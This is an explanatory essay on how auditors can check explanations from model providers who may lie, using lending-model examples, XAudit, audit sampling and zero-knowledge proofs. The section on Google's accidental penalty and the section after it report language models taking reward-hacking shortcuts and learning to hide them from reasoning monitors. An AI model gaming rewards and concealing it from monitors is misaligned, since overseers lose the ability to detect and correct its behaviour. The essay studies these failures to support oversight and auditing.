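If the provider is honest, some kinds of explanation can save an auditor a lot of work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether a particular feature, such as a postcode, ever affects a model's decision. She knows the type of model but not its parameters, and she gets a decision and an explanation for each input she sends.

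Without explanations, an auditor can test random pairs of applicants who differ only in postcode. If the postcode matters for 1% of pairs, she needs to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

Now suppose the model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. It treats the postcode as a number, perhaps a rating of the area, and approves an applicant when:

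3 × income + 4 × savings + 0 × postcode ≥ 10

An applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1 scores 7, so she is 3 points short. The auditor asks for the nearest counterfactual, measuring distance in a straight line. The shortest route to approval changes each feature in proportion to its weight:

change = 3 / (3² + 4² + 0²) × (3, 4, 0) = (0.36, 0.48, 0)

The counterfactual adds 0.36 to income and 0.48 to savings and leaves the postcode unchanged. These changes are in the ratio 3 to 4, so the auditor learns the relative weights, including the zero for postcode. She also learns that someone with an income of 1.36 and savings of 1.48 is exactly on the borderline. With this one honest answer, she can predict every decision the model will make.

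The result depends on how the bank measures distance. If it adds up the changes instead of measuring in a straight line, the smallest change that leads to approval is 0.75 more savings and no change in income. The explanation would then omit income, even though income affects the decision. A bank could use this measure to hide a small weight on postcode without saying anything false, so the auditor needs to choose the measure before requesting the explanation.

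Other explanations are less informative, and anchors may add nothing. For example, the bank could truthfully report that it refuses everyone whose income and savings are both below 1, which reveals little about where it starts approving people. More typical anchors helped in the *XAudit* experiments. On census data, the auditor needed fewer than half as many queries to estimate the model's weights at least as accurately.

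A decision tree reaches a decision through a series of splits, and the explanation is the path an applicant took through them. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree uses a particular feature looks for it on that path. If it isn't there, she changes the input to reach another branch. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri tested this method on trees that predicted credit default, checking whether the trees used the applicant's sex.

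| Maximum depth of the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 17 | 176 |
| 12 | 36 | 276 |
| 15 | 54 | 905 |

### Checking an answer that may be false

Suppose the bank's model also adds 2 × postcode, and the applicant's postcode has a value of 0. The bank hides the postcode term by giving the auditor the same counterfactual as before, with no change to the postcode. The auditor submits an application with an income of 1.36 and savings of 1.48, and the model approves it. The counterfactual has passed the easiest check, which is whether the changes it lists lead to approval.

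The claim that no smaller change would have been enough is false. The bank's counterfactual is 0.6 away from the applicant, but a combination of changes that includes the postcode would get approval at a distance of about 0.56. The auditor could look for a smaller change by testing random points within 0.6 of the applicant. Only about one in 270 would get approval, so she would need around 800 tries for a 95% chance of finding one.

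She can do much better by testing what the bank's answer implies. If postcode doesn't count, an applicant just below the borderline should be refused whatever the postcode. The auditor submits an income of 1.3 and savings of 1.4, first with a postcode of 0 and then with a postcode of 1. The scores are 9.5 and 11.5, so the model refuses the first application and approves the second. Two queries are enough to expose the lie, partly because she could use the false explanation to choose what to test.

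Checking an explanation can also take more work than the explanation saves. An anchor comes with a figure for how often the model makes the same decision in the cases it covers. Estimating that figure to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 samples, according to the formula in *XAudit*. Testing 300 random pairs for the effect of postcode would take far less work. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri conclude that an auditor who thinks the provider is likely to lie should skip the anchors and run the random tests. Bordt and colleagues similarly recommend testing decisions directly.

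All these checks assume that the decisions are genuine. If the bank answers every query using a model other than the one it uses for its real decisions, the auditor can't tell from the answers alone. The bank could give the model to a trusted third party, who answers her queries. Alternatively, the auditor could include some queries whose true answers she already knows, perhaps from applicants' decision letters. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this second method. If a provider has to falsify 120 of 2,000 answers to pass, and the auditor knows the true answers to 20 queries that it can't recognise, she has about a 71% chance of catching at least one change. With 50 known answers, the chance rises to about 95%. A provider that needs to change only a few answers is much harder to catch, so the paper also proposes a protocol that keeps the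 provider from tailoring its changes to the audit.

Access to the model's internals can help here too. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and tested whether an auditor's program could detect when the developer had reported the model's response to a different input. Internal access mattered most for this task, while more queries and computing power mattered most for measuring a gap between two groups. The classifiers were small and built for the experiment, but the results suggest that auditors have a better reason to demand internal access when they suspect the provider than when they are running an ordinary fairness check.

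### Why complex models are harder to check

In a linear model, postcode has the same weight for everyone. A more complex model might use postcode only for self-employed applicants with low savings. An accurate counterfactual for anyone else would not change postcode, and the auditor would be wrong to conclude from it that the model never uses postcode. Confirming that a counterfactual is the nearest one is also computationally hard for some types of model.

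*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves how much data an auditor may need. It treats a local explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the applicant. This covers LIME and anchors but not Shapley values. The auditor gets a random sample of people, with a decision and an explanation for each, and checks each rule against the decisions for the other people in its region.

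If a region contains a share λ of the population, a sample of *n* people will include about *n*λ from it. With 10,000 people and a region covering 1% of the population, the auditor has about 100 cases to compare. If the region covers one person in a million, she will probably have none, and then she can't tell whether the bank made up the explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show that the number of people needed can grow roughly in proportion to 1/λ, whatever method the auditor uses.

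The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one theoretical example with *d* features, a linear explanation of a particular person's result must either disagree with the model for at least a sixth of the people in its region or cover at most 3¹⁻*ᵈ* of the population. With 20 features, that is one person in 1.16 billion. The researchers designed the example to be difficult, and they say anchors can be checked on data with few features. But they conclude that campaign groups can't verify explanations of complex models by pooling the ones their members receive, and that only an auditor with more access could verify them.

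An auditor who can make up her own applicants can get round this by putting as many as she likes inside the region. But she may test combinations of features that no real person has, and a dishonest provider may recognise the applicants as artificial. An explanation that matches the model throughout the region could still mislead her by leaving out the reason she cares about.

### Google's accidental penalty

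An explanation can also become misleading unintentionally. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (October 2026) presented Google's safety work on its new model. The accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

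According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the model had taken 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise, it would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end. The behaviour got worse, but someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, and someone who searched it for suspicious words would have seen a large one.

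This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The reasoning was still partly useful, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective for catching shortcuts than watching its actions and outputs alone. But they warned that if developers train a model to produce reasoning that the monitor won't flag, it may learn to hide its shortcuts rather than stop taking them. Any explanation can lose value in this way. If a bank keeps adjusting its explanations until customers or auditors stop objecting,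 the objections may end without any improvement in the model.

Avoiding such pressure doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models trained with a penalty that only discouraged them from drifting too far from their earlier versions. These models took shortcuts while writing as if they were really solving the problem. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can also increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, and predicts that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had unusually strong control of this kind, which nobody knew when it came out because the test didn't exist yet.

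### What an auditor should ask for

Much of this can be turned into requirements. For a bank's lending model, they might look like this:

| Requirement | What the bank could supply |
|---|---|
| A specific claim | Changing only the postcode would change fewer than 1% of decisions |
| A prediction the auditor can test | The same result on applications that she chooses |
| Known error rates | How often the method missed faults planted in copies of the model, and how often it raised false alarms |
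| Coverage of the whole model | Results for all types of applicant, including small groups |
| Reproducibility | The model version, data, code and settings |
| A record of who produced it | Who ran the analysis, what else they tried, and whether anyone used the explanations in training |

A specific claim is easy to write, but the bank risks being proved wrong. "Income and debt were important factors" is safer for the bank because hardly any result could contradict it. The auditor can test the claim about postcodes by changing the postcode on 300 real applications. If changing the postcode altered 1% of decisions in general, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no changed decisions among the 300. The claim doesn't rule out discrimination through features that correlate with postcode, so she would need separate claims about those.

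Similar tests are possible for language models. CHIVE's claims about how an edit to a prompt would change the model's answers are a good template. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) has a language model label network traffic as an attack or as harmless, then quote the parts of the input that support the label and name one edit that should reverse it. The researchers then run the model on the quoted parts alone, and on the input without them. If the quoted parts are the reason for the label, it should stay the same in the first test and change in the second. The same model produces both the label and the explanation, but that matters less when someone can test the explanation.

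Testing costs more when answers vary, because an auditor needs many answers to each prompt. With 300 pairs of prompts and 30 answers to each prompt, she has to collect 18,000 answers. This is affordable for short answers but could be expensive for an agent that works on each task for hours. The tests also won't reveal a fault that appears only when the model detects no sign of testing.

Error rates are the hardest requirement to meet. A bank can train dozens of copies of a small lending model, plant a fault in some of them, and see whether someone with the explanation finds it. Even if that person finds the fault in all 30 faulty copies, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the method misses fewer than about 10% of such faults. The bank also needs to test copies without the fault, because a method that flags every model would also find every fault. Developers cannot train that many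 copies of a frontier model from scratch. They can fine-tune a few instead, but faults planted that way may be easier to find than natural ones.

An error rate also applies only to the kinds of fault tested. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four open language models. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further access did not always help the probes detect kinds of lie they had not been trained on. A developer should therefore report which faults it tested and say that the error rate for others is unknown.

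How well an explanation covers a model's decisions depends on who picks the cases. A bank that chooses ten decisions to explain can leave out the embarrassing ones, so the auditor should draw the sample. A random sample may still miss small groups. If self-employed people with low savings make up 1% of applicants, a sample of 300 will include about three of them, and the auditor should add more. This kind of sampling is manageable for a lending model that makes one type of decision. For a general-purpose language model, nobody can list all the situations in which it will be used, so the auditor can realistically require a clear statement of which uses the explanation covers.

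Making the analysis reproducible should take the bank little work, because it already has the code and settings. If the auditor can't take the model away, she can rerun the analysis on the bank's computers. Some methods use random samples, so her scores may differ slightly, and the bank should say how much variation to expect. Rerunning the analysis will expose invented or mistaken results, but it won't show whether the method itself is misleading.

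The record of who produced the explanation fills part of that gap by showing which alternatives the bank rejected. The record would have to include unsuccessful attempts, which companies seldom have a reason to keep. *Adversarial Multiplicity* suggests pre-registration, where the bank files its plan for choosing a model before it starts. An auditor with the code and data can then check whether the final model came from that plan. She could ask for a similar plan for the explanation method. The bank could still run secret trials before filing, but it would have to lie to the auditor about them. *Adversarial Multiplicity* assumes that developers would rather describe manipulation vaguely than risk the penalties for fabrication.

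Google's case shows why an explanation for an auditor should include how the developer used explanations in training. A developer can easily log which parts of a model's output affected its rewards. But Google applied its penalty by accident, so an auditor should check the training code as well as ask the staff.

### Proof that the explanation was computed as stated

A zero-knowledge proof may let auditors check which model and method a company used without taking its word for it. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For example, *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes a citizen who could prove that she qualifies for a benefit without disclosing her income.

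Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply this to explanations from LIME:

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. If the bank later changes the weights, they will no longer match the commitment. It can also commit to the settings for LIME.
2. A customer submits her details and a random number. The bank combines her number with one it committed to earlier, and the result determines which altered inputs LIME will use. The bank therefore can't pick inputs that make its model look good.
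3. The bank returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it ran LIME correctly on the committed model.
4. The customer's software checks the proof without seeing the weights.

For small neural networks, producing a proof took at most a minute and a half on a server with 64 processors, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. At that rate, a bank with a million applications a year would need up to 25,000 hours of server time, or about three servers running all year, which a large bank could afford. An auditor who wanted only 1,000 proofs would need up to about a day. But such proofs add a lot of computation, and these networks were tiny compared with a language model, so the figures don't show that the method would be practical for one.

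If the bank had to give proofs to its customers and its auditor, they could all confirm that their answers came from the same committed model, which an auditor can't do with queries alone. The proofs would also prevent the bank from inventing an explanation or changing LIME's settings from one applicant to the next.

A proof that a bank ran an explanation method correctly can't show that the explanation is good. The bank could commit to a model like the one Slack and colleagues described, which appears unbiased on artificial inputs, and then prove that it ran LIME correctly. It could also choose the model and settings that produce the most flattering explanation before committing to them. The proof makes an explanation reproducible without disclosing the model, but the auditor still needs a claim to test, error rates and a record of what the bank tried beforehand.

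Meeting all these requirements for a complex model could cost more than using a simpler one. Bordt and colleagues argue that if society isn't willing to give a company any discretion over how it explains a decision, the only solution is to require a model that people can interpret directly. Such a model may lose little or no accuracy, as with the census models that Kaur and colleagues used. If a bank finds the same with its lending data, an auditor could reasonably ask it to justify using the complex model.
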